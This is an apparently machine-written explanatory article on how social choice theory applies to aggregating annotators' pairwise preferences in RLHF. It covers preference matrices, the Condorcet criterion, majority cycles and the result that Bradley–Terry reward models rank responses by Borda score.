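# The Borda count, the von Neumann winner and the Condorcet criterion in aggregating human preferences over AI outputs

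## How annotators' comparisons become a preference matrix

Companies that build large language models train them partly on people's judgments of which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Annotators often disagree, and training has to turn their conflicting choices into a single model. In social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups combine individual preferences into collective decisions, this is a voting problem. The responses are the candidates, the annotators are the voters, and the training method acts as the voting rule, even if no one chose it for that purpose.

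Two such rules matter most for language models. The Borda count scores each response by the average share of annotators who prefer it to the other responses. The von Neumann winner is a probability distribution over responses that wins at least half the time, on average, against every response. People usually compare the two rules by whether they meet the Condorcet criterion, which says that a rule should choose a response if it beats each of the others in a head-to-head majority vote. Both rules require only the share of annotators who prefer each response to each of the others, and the preference matrix is the table of those shares.

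### How developers collect comparisons

The standard way to train on human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can answer users' questions. They then collect comparisons and use them to fit a reward model, which gives each response a numerical score. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses with high scores.

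An annotator reads a prompt and two responses, usually from a recent version of the model in training, and marks the better one. Many interfaces offer a scale instead. A five-point scale runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better"; an eight-point scale has no middle, so annotators cannot mark a tie. Developers commonly discard this extra detail before training. Anthropic's 2022 paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant, quoted in *Decoding Alignment* (2025), excluded ties and comparisons marked with the weakest preference, and treated the rest "as binary and of equal weight".

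Most of this work is done privately. Developers buy comparisons from specialist vendors, who deliver them in weekly batches under detailed instructions. Lambert reports that leading laboratories still regard their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Outsiders therefore depend on public datasets, few of which suit a voting analysis. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compares its dataset, Community Alignment, with two earlier ones: HH, which Anthropic released with its 2022 paper, and PRISM, whose annotators came from many backgrounds.

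| Dataset | Comparisons | Annotators | Annotators per prompt | Labels traceable to individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 169,352 | 115 | 1 | No |
| PRISM | 27,172 | 1,500 | 1 | Yes |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 3,603 | at least 10 for 2,582 prompts | Yes |

When each prompt has only one annotator, developers can't directly observe what share of people prefers one response to another. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) points out that social choice theory usually assumes a fixed list of candidates and that every voter ranks all of them, whereas an annotator sees only a few of the unlimited possible responses. The preference matrix is therefore mostly an idealization, the table developers would have if they could ask the whole population about every pair.

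### Whether disagreement is noise

When annotators disagree about which response is better, a voting rule is needed only if they want different things. If one response is better and some annotators missed it, the task is to filter out their mistakes. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement as noise when it comes from inattention, unclear guidelines or error, and as signal when the task makes annotators draw on their own beliefs and experience.

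Both kinds occur, and the best evidence on the mix is *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024). They obtained the individual labels for two datasets that had been released with only pooled labels. Annotators diverged over which response was better in about 39% of pairs in MultiPref, where four annotators judged each of 10,000 pairs, and in 24% of pairs in HelpSteer2, where three to five annotators judged each of 12,000. Both counts leave out pairs on which everyone's preference was slight or a tie. They also read samples of the disputed pairs to find the causes. Length played a part in 38% of the sampled MultiPref disputes and 44% of the HelpSteer2 ones, formatting in 20% and 32%, an ambiguous prompt in 20% and 22%, and errors in the responses, which annotators may miss or weigh differently, in 14% and 24%.

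These shares are rough, because the samples were small and one dispute can have several causes. Still, they suggest that most disagreement isn't due to carelessness. They also show that much of it concerns taste, such as whether the answer to a question about necklaces should be 53 words long or 356, rather than moral or political conviction.

Annotators' comparisons reveal differences in values when the responses they compare differ in those values. Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among four responses to everyday prompts, three of which the researchers had selected to differ in values, such as secular versus traditional. Most people in each country were near the middle, but a substantial number leaned clearly each way. When the researchers instead sampled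 four responses from a language model in the usual way, the set included a traditional-leaning response only 15% of the time, averaged over the models tested. Annotators may then appear to agree because they never saw a response they would have disagreed about.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), however, argues that some labels record a weak preference formed on the spot, and some record no preference at all. A 60–40 split could come from 60% of annotators who firmly prefer A and 40% who firmly prefer B, or from 20% who prefer A and 80% who click at random, since half of the random clicks also land on A. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) separates systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation, which it cannot. A single pooled percentage is not enough to tell them apart. The annotators in the examples below all hold firm rankings, so every split there is a real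 disagreement.

### The preference matrix and the majority margin

A preference matrix covers one prompt and a list of responses to it. For every pair of responses y and z, it records P(y beats z), the share of annotators who prefer y to z. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of the field by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), defines P(y beats z) as the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers y. The two entries for a pair add up to 1. If the interface allows ties, each tie counts as half a vote for each response.

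It is often handier to work with the majority margin:

M(y,z) = P(y beats z) − P(z beats y)

The margin is positive when a majority prefers y, zero when annotators split evenly, and 1 when everyone prefers y. If 60% of annotators prefer y, the margin is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Swapping the two responses flips the margin's sign.

In the first of two small examples, the 60–40 example, 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. Each matrix entry, P(X beats Y), is the total share of annotators in the groups that rank X above Y. Only the 60% group ranks A above B or above C, so P(A beats B) and P(A beats C) are both 0.6. Both groups rank B above C, so P(B beats C) is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0. Each cell below shows the share of annotators who prefer the row's response to the column's.

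| 60–40 example | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| **B** | 0.4 | – | 1.0 |
| **C** | 0.4 | 0.0 | – |

In the cycle example, 30% of annotators rank A, B, C; 40% rank B, C, A; and 30% rank C, A, B. The first and third groups place A above B, so P(A beats B) = 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. The first and second groups place B above C, so P(B beats C) = 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. The second and third groups place C above A, so P(C beats A) = 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7.

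| Cycle example | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| **B** | 0.4 | – | 0.7 |
| **C** | 0.7 | 0.3 | – |

Here majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, a pattern known as a majority cycle. Each annotator has a consistent ranking from best to worst, and the cycle arises only from combining the rankings.

### What pooling discards

Adding up the labels loses the link between a vote and the person who cast it. Suppose half the annotators rank A, B, C and the other half rank C, B, A. Every entry of the matrix is 0.5. The entries are the same if half rank B, A, C and half rank C, A, B, even though everyone's second choice is now A instead of B. Annotators choosing at random would also produce this matrix. Even a separate matrix for each prompt doesn't show whether the 40% who are outvoted on one prompt are the same people who are outvoted on the next. Some publishers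 pool the labels before releasing the data. HelpSteer2 first came out with only the mean of its annotators' scores, as *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) notes, and its makers added the individual labels later.

The matrix also omits how strongly annotators felt. An annotator who finds a response dangerous and one who finds it slightly wordy each cast one vote against it. Some datasets do record strength. MultiPref annotators, for example, marked each preference as clear or slight. The usual reward model doesn't use that information. *ResponseRank* (2025) proposes a way to train on preference strength and uses the usual model as its baseline. The omission matters most to anyone who wants the response with the greatest total benefit, because that total depends on how much each person benefits as well as how many do.

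### From comparisons to a trained model

A reward model gives each response y a single number, its reward r(y). Developers usually build it from a language model by adding a small final layer that outputs one score. To connect scores with votes they adopt the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption that

P(y beats z) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z)))

Equal rewards predict an even split, and a gap of about 0.41 predicts 60–40. Only the gap matters, so adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing. Fitting means choosing the rewards that make the recorded labels most probable, but sometimes no rewards fit exactly. In the 60–40 example, A needs a lead of 0.41 over both B and C. That makes B and C equal and predicts an even split between them, though every annotator prefers B to C. In the cycle example, A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A, which is impossible. In such cases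 the fitted rewards can only approximate the recorded preferences, and under ideal conditions they rank the responses as the Borda count does.

The last step trains the language model itself. Researchers call the model a policy when they view it as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt, and the reference policy is the model as it stood before preference training. Training raises the average reward of the policy's responses minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The penalty is usually a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the policy's responses, of the logarithm of the ratio of each response's new probability to its old one. Developers include the penalty because the reward model only approximates human judgment, and optimizing too hard for its scores produces responses that exploit its errors. If the penalty is small,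 training can push most of the probability onto the top-scoring responses. Increasing it keeps the policy closer to the reference policy.

### Training methods as voting rules

A voting rule turns the annotators' preferences into a collective result. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, distinguishes rules that return a single winner from rules that return a full ranking. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, add rules that return a probability distribution over responses, which suits language models because they already sample their answers from a distribution. Training methods produce the same kinds of result. A reward model's scores rank the responses, and a trained policy is a distribution over them. But a reward model must also score responses no annotator has seen, so Dai and Fleisig define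 a voting rule for this setting as a function that can score any response.

The choice of rule can decide the outcome. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters: 4 rank A, B, C; 4 rank A, C, B; 9 rank B, C, A; 4 rank C, A, B; and 2 rank C, B, A. The Borda count puts C first. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, puts A first. Ranked pairs, which here resolves a majority cycle by ignoring its narrowest majority (12 to 11 for A over B), puts B first. Instant runoff needs the voters' full rankings, since it counts first places. The preference matrix alone is enough to compute the Borda count, ranked pairs and the von Neumann winner.

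## The Condorcet criterion

A Condorcet winner is a response that beats every other response in a head-to-head majority vote. Response y is the Condorcet winner if the majority margin M(y,z) is positive for every other response z. A list of responses can have at most one, since two responses can't each beat the other. The Condorcet criterion requires a rule to choose the Condorcet winner whenever one exists. It is named after the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who wrote about majority voting in 1785.

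In the 60–40 example, A is the Condorcet winner, because 60% of annotators prefer it to B and 60% prefer it to C. C is the Condorcet loser, a response that loses to every other, because 60% prefer A to it and everyone prefers B to it. The cycle example has neither a Condorcet winner nor a Condorcet loser, since each response beats one of the other two and loses to the other.

The weaker majority criterion requires a rule to choose any response that more than half of annotators rank first. Such a response beats every other response head to head, so it is the Condorcet winner, and every Condorcet consistent rule meets the majority criterion. But a Condorcet winner may have few first places. If 40% of annotators rank A, B, C; 35% rank C, B, A; and 25% rank B, A, C, then B beats A by 60 to 40 and C by 65 to 35, although only a quarter of annotators rank it first. In the earlier 60–40 example,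 both criteria require A. Neither applies to the cycle example, which has no Condorcet winner and no response with more than 40% of the first places.

### The Smith set and whole rankings

When no single response beats all the others, the members of a group may still each beat every response outside it. The smallest such group is the Smith set. In the 60–40 example it contains only A. In the cycle example it contains all three responses, because any smaller group includes a response that loses to one left out.

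Requiring a rule to choose from the Smith set excludes some choices that the Condorcet criterion permits. If developers add a response D to the cycle example and every annotator ranks it last, there is still no Condorcet winner, so a rule could choose D without violating the criterion. The Smith set is still A, B and C, so a rule confined to it could not choose D. If every annotator ranks D first instead, D is the Condorcet winner, even though A, B and C still form a cycle below it.

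Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, show that when no pair of responses is tied, a list without a Condorcet winner must contain a cycle. Every response on such a list loses to another, so a path that moves from each response to one that beats it never has to stop. Because the list is finite, the path eventually returns to a response it has already passed. They also show that any cycle of more than three responses contains a cycle of three. If y₁ beats y₂ and y₂ beats y₃ in the longer cycle, then either y₃ beats y₁, which completes a cycle of three, or y₁ beats y₃, and dropping y₂ leaves a shorter cycle to which the same step applies.

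Reward models score every response, so a requirement about only the top response does not test most of their output. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) therefore examines reward learning using pairwise majority consistency, a requirement on whole rankings. As *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) defines it, a ranking is majority consistent if it places y above z exactly when a majority prefers y to z, and a rule must return that ranking whenever it exists. In the 60–40 example, the ranking is A, B, C. The cycle example has no such ranking, because a majority prefers some other response to whichever one is placed first.

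Pairwise majority consistency determines every position in the ranking, but it applies less often than the Condorcet criterion because a cycle among any of the responses means that no ranking can agree with every majority. Liu and colleagues prove that reward scores can likewise agree with every majority if and only if there is no cycle. Without cycles, one can construct these scores by giving the Condorcet winner the highest score, removing it, and repeating with the remaining responses.

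### The case for following majorities

The criterion compares each pair of responses by majority vote, with every annotator's vote counting equally. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority voting is the only rule for two options that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and responds positively to changes of mind. The last condition means that if option A is tied or ahead and one voter moves toward A, then A wins.

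The proof starts with a rule that treats voters alike, so its result depends only on how many voters favor each option. When those numbers are equal, swapping the names of the options changes nothing, so a rule that also treats the options alike must declare a tie. If one voter then moves to A, A wins, and further moves to A keep it ahead.

The Condorcet criterion extends majority rule to longer lists by requiring that a response win overall if it would win every two-way vote. May's theorem doesn't establish this extension, which also assumes that the presence of a third response, C, shouldn't change the verdict between A and B. Someone can accept majority rule for pairs but reject this assumption, arguing that an annotator's opinion of C helps to show how much better A is than B.

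Another argument for the criterion is that if a rule passes over the Condorcet winner, a majority of annotators can object that they prefer it to the response chosen. In the 60–40 example, 60% would object to B because they prefer A, and everyone would object to C because they prefer B. Only 40% would object to A. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) counts Condorcet consistency among the properties that training methods should have, and argues that standard RLHF lacks it.

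### Intensity and cycles

The main objection is that the criterion doesn't account for how strongly people prefer one response to another. Suppose the annotators in the 60–40 example rate their benefit from each response between 0 and 1. The 60% group rates A 1, B 0.9 and C 0. The 40% group rates B 1, C 0.5 and A 0. The average benefit is 0.6 for A and 0.94 for B, but the criterion requires choosing A.

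May's theorem assumes that voters report only which option they prefer, so it doesn't justify the Condorcet criterion when they can also report ratings. Other rules then meet his conditions too, including choosing the option with the highest average rating. Defenders of the criterion can reply that one person's 0.9 may mean the same as another's 0.5, and that annotators who know their ratings will be averaged have a reason to exaggerate. Pairwise votes avoid both problems because they don't record how strongly people prefer an option.

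The criterion also doesn't restrict the choice when majorities cycle. In the cycle example, for each response, a majority prefers one of the others. A rule could choose B because the majority against it is the smallest, at 60%, or randomize over the three responses, as the von Neumann winner does.

### A version for reward models

Dai and Fleisig adapt the criterion to reward models. They describe each text by numerical features and each person by weights on those features, so a person's reward for a text is the weighted sum of its features. They also allow a tolerance, ε, because very small differences in reward may not matter. They call a reward model Condorcet consistent if, whenever one response's average reward across the population exceeds another's by more than ε, the model also scores the first above the second by more than ε.

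Dai and Fleisig say this captures the idea of majority preference, but it compares average rewards instead of counting how many annotators prefer each response. With the ratings above, B's average exceeds A's by 0.34. For any tolerance smaller than that, their version requires the reward model to score B above A, although 60% of annotators prefer A. Average rewards also can't cycle, since each response has a single average. The adapted criterion therefore answers the objections about intensity and cycles, but only by giving up majority rule. Dai and Fleisig see no clear way to adapt the majority criterion, because a reward model isn't meant to choose a single winner.

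### When a Condorcet winner exists

If the Bradley–Terry model describes annotators exactly, a Condorcet winner always exists, apart from ties. P(y beats z) is above one half exactly when r(y) is greater than r(z), so the response with the highest reward beats every other, and sorting the responses by reward gives the majority-consistent ranking. A Condorcet winner can also exist when the model doesn't hold, as in the 60–40 example, where no Bradley–Terry rewards reproduce the shares.

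Liu and colleagues show that majority cycles become almost certain as the list of responses grows. They assume a fixed panel of m labelers, at least three, each of whom independently draws a strict ranking of n responses from a Luce model. In this model every response has a positive weight. A labeler picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then a second choice from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. The weights must stay between two fixed positive bounds however long the list becomes. Under these assumptions,

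P(majority cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that depend on the number of labelers and the bounds. The chance of avoiding a cycle therefore shrinks at least exponentially with n.

The chance of a Condorcet winner falls more slowly, because a cycle lower in the list does not affect the winner. Apart from logarithmic factors, it falls in proportion to n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉), where n is the length of the list, m is the number of labelers, and ⌈m/2⌉ is m/2 rounded up. With three labelers this is 1/√n, so making the list 100 times as long makes a winner about a tenth as likely. With an even number of labelers it is 1/n. The chance still goes to zero if a minority of the panel has arbitrary rankings, as long as enough of the others follow the Luce model.

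These results describe small panels and don't imply that the wider population has cyclic preferences. In a Luce model, the chance that a labeler prefers y to z is y's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley–Terry model, with each response's reward equal to the logarithm of its weight. If one response has the largest weight, the population has a Condorcet winner, and the cycles arise from sampling. When 60% of a population prefers A to B, a randomly chosen panel of three has a majority for B about 35% of the time; a panel of 101 does so about 2% of the time. Such reversals can form a cycle, which is more likely when there are many similar responses. The theorem is a good reason to distrust majorities based on a few labels.

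Whole populations can have cycles too, if their preferences don't follow Bradley–Terry. For three responses, Liu and colleagues estimate by simulation that about 6% of the possible mixtures of the six rankings produce a cycle. This estimate treats every mixture as equally likely, but real preferences often have a structure that prevents cycles. For example, if responses differ only in length and each annotator prefers whichever is closer to their own ideal length, the favorite of the annotator with the median ideal is a Condorcet winner. It beats any longer response because everyone whose ideal is the same or shorter prefers it, and it beats any shorter response because everyone whose ideal is the same or longer prefers it.

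### Evidence from real comparisons

Condorcet winners are common in elections, though less so in informal polls. *BallotRank* (2026) reports a Condorcet winner in 98.7% of 1,070 Scottish council elections and in 73.6% of 22,309 polls on a free online voting service. The remaining cases may not all be cycles, because a tie can also prevent any candidate from beating every other.

Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, tested how the number of options affects whether a Condorcet winner exists. They drew groups of different sizes from 136 search rankers, programs that order documents in response to a query. To compare two rankers, they mixed their results into one list and simulated the clicks of a user looking for general information on a broad topic. The share of groups with a Condorcet winner dropped rapidly as the groups grew, and Dudík and colleagues judged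 the assumption that one exists "too unreliable to be practical". Because the users were simulated and the options weren't texts, the rates don't carry over to language models. The experiment does show that Condorcet winners can become rare even without the independent random rankings that Liu and colleagues assume.

The closest evidence on language models comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models and vote for one. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) tested whether any single score per model could explain the votes. The test uses log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of votes for one side to votes for the other. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must add up to zero, because each is a difference between two rewards. In the cycle example, they add up to about 2.1.

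Xing analyzed 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 models, after dropping ties and pairs with few votes. The part of the log-odds that no set of model scores could explain made up 4.2% of their total squared size. Simulated votes that followed Bradley–Terry exactly gave 2.5% on average, and fewer than 1 in 100 simulations reached 4.2%. The misfit was small but statistically significant, though the evidence for it weakened when Xing counted ties as half wins (p = 0.06).

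A misfit of this kind isn't necessarily a majority cycle. If 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer A to C, the log-odds around the loop add up to 0.41, yet A is the Condorcet winner. No individual trio of models stood out in Xing's data. The votes also pool many prompts and people, so they compare models overall, not responses to a single prompt. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) found another departure from Bradley–Terry in 1.8 million Arena votes: votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as Bradley–Terry predicts. Correcting for this barely changed the leaderboard's order. Both findings show that Bradley–Terry gets the size of some majorities wrong, but neither shows that the majorities form a cycle.

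Finding cycles among responses to one prompt requires at least three responses and several people's judgments of every pair. *Whose Gold?* (2026) notes that few datasets have several annotators per item and include their individual labels. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) tested whether a model can learn cycles, using cyclic examples constructed from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. This test can't measure how often annotators' preferences cycle, which remains unknown.

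### Inconsistency within one judge

A single person can also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A on different occasions. More careful labeling might remove this inconsistency, but it wouldn't remove the conflict in the cycle example, where each annotator is consistent and the disagreement is between people. Xing models a vote as the true difference in value, scaled by the annotator's attention, plus a default tendency such as a liking for familiar formats. If all annotators share the same values, uneven attention alone can change the size of a majority but not reverse it, while default tendencies that differ from pair to pair can reverse majorities and so create a cycle.

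Developers often replace human annotators with language models, which are also inconsistent. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4-Turbo made inconsistent choices when comparing the answers of three models, generally more so when the models were close in quality. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo was even more inconsistent, perhaps because it couldn't tell the answers apart. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes instead that a language model switches between several consistent orderings, and that pooling its choices produces a cycle, as pooling annotators' votes can. Under either explanation, the cycle comes from the judge, so a developer who trains on its comparisons may have to resolve cycles that don't exist in users' preferences.

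## The Borda count and why reward learning follows it

The Borda count is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, a French mathematician whose memoir on elections appeared in 1784. Each voter ranks the m candidates, giving m − 1 points to the first, m − 2 to the second, and so on down to 0 for the last. The candidate with the most total points wins.

With three responses, first, second and third place earn 2, 1 and 0 points. In the 60–40 example, A earns 2 points from each annotator in the 60% group and none from the others, an average of 1.2. B averages 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4 and C averages 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, so B wins.

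### From ballot points to pairwise wins

A response's points on a ballot equal the number of responses below it. An annotator who ranks A, B, C gives A 2 points because A is above both B and C. Each point is therefore one pairwise win, and averaging over annotators gives

average points of y = sum of P(y beats z) over every other response z

In the 60–40 example, A's sum is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, the same as on the ballots. So the preference matrix is enough to compute the Borda count, even though Borda defined it for full rankings.

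The Borda count can also be computed from majority margins. *An axiomatic characterization of the Borda mean rule* gives a formula in which a response's average points equal (m − 1)/2 plus half the sum of its margins, where m is the number of responses. A has two margins of 0.2, so its average is 1 + (0.2 + 0.2)/2 = 1.2. A wide win adds more than a narrow one, so the Borda count depends on the size of each majority as well as which side has it.

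Most other ways of awarding points require the full ballots. For example, the matrix is the same whether annotators split evenly between the rankings ABC and CBA or between BAC and CAB. If only first places earn points, A finishes ahead of B on the first set of ballots and behind B on the second. The order of A and B stays the same only if second place is worth the average of first and last place. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) extends this argument to longer lists and shows that the Borda count, with its equal steps between places, is the only points-based rule that pairwise shares can determine.

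### Borda scores under a comparison distribution

Dividing a response's average points by m − 1 gives its Borda score, which is the share of annotators who prefer it to another response on the list, averaged over all the other responses.

| Borda score | 60–40 example | Cycle example |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | (0.6 + 0.6)/2 = 0.60 | (0.6 + 0.3)/2 = 0.45 |
| **B** | (0.4 + 1.0)/2 = 0.70 | (0.4 + 0.7)/2 = 0.55 |
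| **C** | (0.4 + 0.0)/2 = 0.20 | (0.7 + 0.3)/2 = 0.50 |

B has the highest score in both examples. In the 60–40 example it finishes ahead of A, the Condorcet winner.

When developers sample responses from a language model, some come up more often than others. Halpern and colleagues therefore define the score relative to a comparison distribution D, which gives the probability that each response to the prompt turns up in a comparison:

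Borda(y) = average of P(y beats z), with z drawn from D

If the draw produces y itself, that counts as half a win. When all responses are equally likely to be drawn, this moves every score toward one half without changing their order. The scores of A, B and C in the 60–40 example become 0.57, 0.63 and 0.30.

When the responses aren't equally likely to be drawn, their order can depend on D. In the 60–40 example, B outscores A only if C makes up more than a fifth of the draws. B leads because everyone prefers it to C, and that counts for less when C is rare. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equally common types of user and three responses, where raising the third response's share of the draws from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. More data would not remove this effect, because D is part of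 the definition of the score.

### The theorem and its proof

Under ideal conditions, fitting a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks responses by their Borda scores. To state this exactly, write σ(t) for the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−t)), so that the model's predicted share for y over z is σ(r(y) − r(z)). The best-fitting rewards minimize the loss

L(r) = − sum over y and z of D(y) D(z) P(y beats z) log σ(r(y) − r(z))

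The loss is large when the model gives a low probability to choices that annotators often make. The theorem says that if finite rewards r minimize this loss, then for any two responses that D can produce,

r(y) > r(z) exactly when Borda(y) > Borda(z)

The proof begins with a single pair. Let p be the observed share of annotators who prefer y to z, and q the share the model predicts. The pair contributes −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q) to the loss, apart from its weight. Raising r(y) slightly raises q at the rate q(1 − q), because that is the slope of the logistic function. The pair's loss then changes at the rate

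−p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = q − p

So a higher reward for y reduces the loss on pairs where the model predicts too few wins for y, and increases it on pairs where the model predicts too many. At the minimum, these effects must cancel for every response. Setting the derivative with respect to r(y) to zero gives

average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over z = average of P(y beats z) over z = Borda(y)

The model may get individual pairs wrong, but it predicts every response's average win rate correctly.

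Let f(t) be the average of σ(t − r(z)) over z, which is the win rate the model would predict for a response with reward t. This function is the same for every response, and it increases with t because each term in the average does. By the equation above, Borda(y) = f(r(y)), so ranking responses by reward gives the same order as ranking them by Borda score.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that every pair of responses is compared as often as independent draws from D would produce it. It also assumes unlimited data, so that the recorded shares equal those in the whole population, and a reward model that can give each response any reward, regardless of the rewards it gives similar responses. Real training meets these conditions only roughly. Under the theorem, the fitted rewards follow the Borda scores even if Bradley–Terry describes annotators incorrectly. If it describes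 them correctly, the Borda ranking also agrees with the true rewards.

The theorem also requires that finite best-fitting rewards exist. If every annotator ranks a response D last, lowering its reward always improves the fit, so no finite value is best. Lester Ford showed in 1957 that a unique fit exists if, however the responses are divided into two groups, each group contains a response that wins some votes against a response in the other. The 60–40 example meets this condition even though nobody prefers C to B, because C wins 40% of the votes against A.

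Siththaranjan and colleagues avoid the problem by penalizing the squares of the rewards, which keeps the rewards finite. This penalty is separate from the one that keeps the trained policy near the reference policy. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) show in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that, with the penalty on rewards, each response's observed average win rate equals its predicted average win rate plus a multiple of its own reward. That sum still rises with the reward, so the fitted rewards still follow the Borda order.

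The logistic function, however, is essential. With another S-shaped curve, such as the normal curve that the psychologist Louis Thurstone used in the 1920s, the slope no longer cancels to leave q − p. The fit then gives some pairs' errors more weight than others, and average win rates need not match. Bühlmann and Huber proved in 1963 that Bradley–Terry is the only model based solely on the difference between two scores whose fitted order always agrees with the order of total wins.

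### The fit in the 60–40 example

Only differences in reward matter, so we can set A's reward to 0. The best-fitting rewards are then about 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. This ranks B first, A second and C third, the same order as the Borda scores.

| Pair | Observed share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 60% | 42% |
| A beats C | 60% | 78% |
| B beats C | 100% | 82% |

The model predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, when the true figure is 40%. All three predictions are off by about 18 percentage points, yet the average predicted shares match the true averages. A's predicted shares add up to 42 + 78 = 120, the same as 60 + 60. B's add up to 58 + 82 = 140, the same as 40 + 100.

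The errors form a cycle in which the model underestimates A's share against B, B's share against C, and C's share against A, all by the same amount. With three equally likely responses, the errors always have this form because each response's two errors must cancel. Fitting a reward model removes the cyclic part of the preferences and keeps the part that a single score per response can express.

The cycle example shows the same thing. Its best-fitting rewards are about 0 for A, 0.27 for B and 0.13 for C. With these rewards, the model predicts that B beats A 57% of the time, B beats C 53% and C beats A 53%, but the observed figures are 40%, 70% and 70%. The fitted rewards don't show that the majorities formed a cycle.

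Rewards of 0.41 for A and 0 for both B and C would reproduce A's two 60% majorities, but their loss, added over the three pairs with equal weight, is 2.04, compared with 1.68 for the best fit. Most of that difference comes from separating B from C. The best fit that gives A and B equal rewards has a loss of 1.69, so placing B above A improves the fit only slightly. In theory B's reward is higher than A's, but a developer with a small sample could easily get the opposite order.

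### From chess tournaments to RLHF

The mathematics is much older than language models. In *Die Berechnung der Turnier-Ergebnisse als ein Maximumproblem der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung* (1929), Zermelo estimated the strength of each chess player from tournament results, using what is now called the Bradley–Terry model. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model in 1952 without citing him. Elo chess ratings are based on the same model.

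Zermelo was mainly interested in tournaments where some pairs of players meet more often than others, since a player's total score then depends partly on the opponents. Glickman writes in *Introductory note to 1928*, a commentary on Zermelo's paper, that Zermelo also proved that when everyone plays everyone else equally often, the fitted strengths rank the players in the same order as their total scores. A player's total score in such a tournament is a Borda score with games in place of votes. Ford independently proved the same result in 1957.

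Halpern and colleagues trace the matching of predicted and observed wins from Zermelo through several rediscoveries, which generally relied on the assumption that the Bradley–Terry model was true. They credit Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues (2009), in *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking*, with the version closest to the theorem above. Siththaranjan and colleagues then applied it to RLHF, where the contestants are responses judged by people who disagree.

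They also checked the theorem in a small simulation. The options were numbers between 0 and 1. Options below 0.8 were worth their own value to everyone, while each option from 0.8 up was worth twice its value to half the population and nothing to the other half. Average utility therefore rises smoothly across the range, but the Borda score falls from about 0.9 to about 0.45 at 0.8, because half the population now ranks the option at the bottom. The learned rewards closely followed the Borda score. This confirms the theorem's prediction under conditions close to its assumptions, but the simulation did not test a reward model trained on text.

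### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity. In a case they describe, a company trains a college admissions assistant on its customers' feedback. Whether customers want to read about a grant for low-income students depends on their income, but the reward model's only inputs are the prompt and the response.

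Hidden context can also vary within one person, who may judge differently on different days or make random errors. Developers may also combine labels collected under different instructions, with some annotators choosing the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The proof still applies because it uses only the overall share of labels that favor each response, so the fitted rewards follow the Borda count over the mixture of people, moods and instructions that produced the labels.

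Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on Anthropic's HH dataset, which contains both helpfulness and harmlessness labels. Before training, they had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data under the opposite instruction, so that the prompt wouldn't reveal which instruction applied. They then tested the models on 187 pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a language model into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness labels gave the harmful response the higher reward in 52.4% of pairs, the one trained on harmlessness labels in 3.7%, and the one trained on both in 25.1%. This shows that combining instructions produces a compromise between them, but not that the compromise is the Borda count, since other kinds of averaging would also give a figure in between.

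A single reward can't show whether a response is mediocre to everyone or excellent to some and terrible to others. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore propose a model that predicts a range of scores for each response. In one version, differences between responses accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the model learned only from helpfulness labels, and 77% when it learned only from harmlessness labels. When it learned from both, they accounted for only 53%, a sign that something outside the text was affecting the labels. Ranking responses by the low end of their range reduced the jailbreak rate to 13.4% in the better of two versions, and accuracy on helpfulness was only two points below the ordinary model's.

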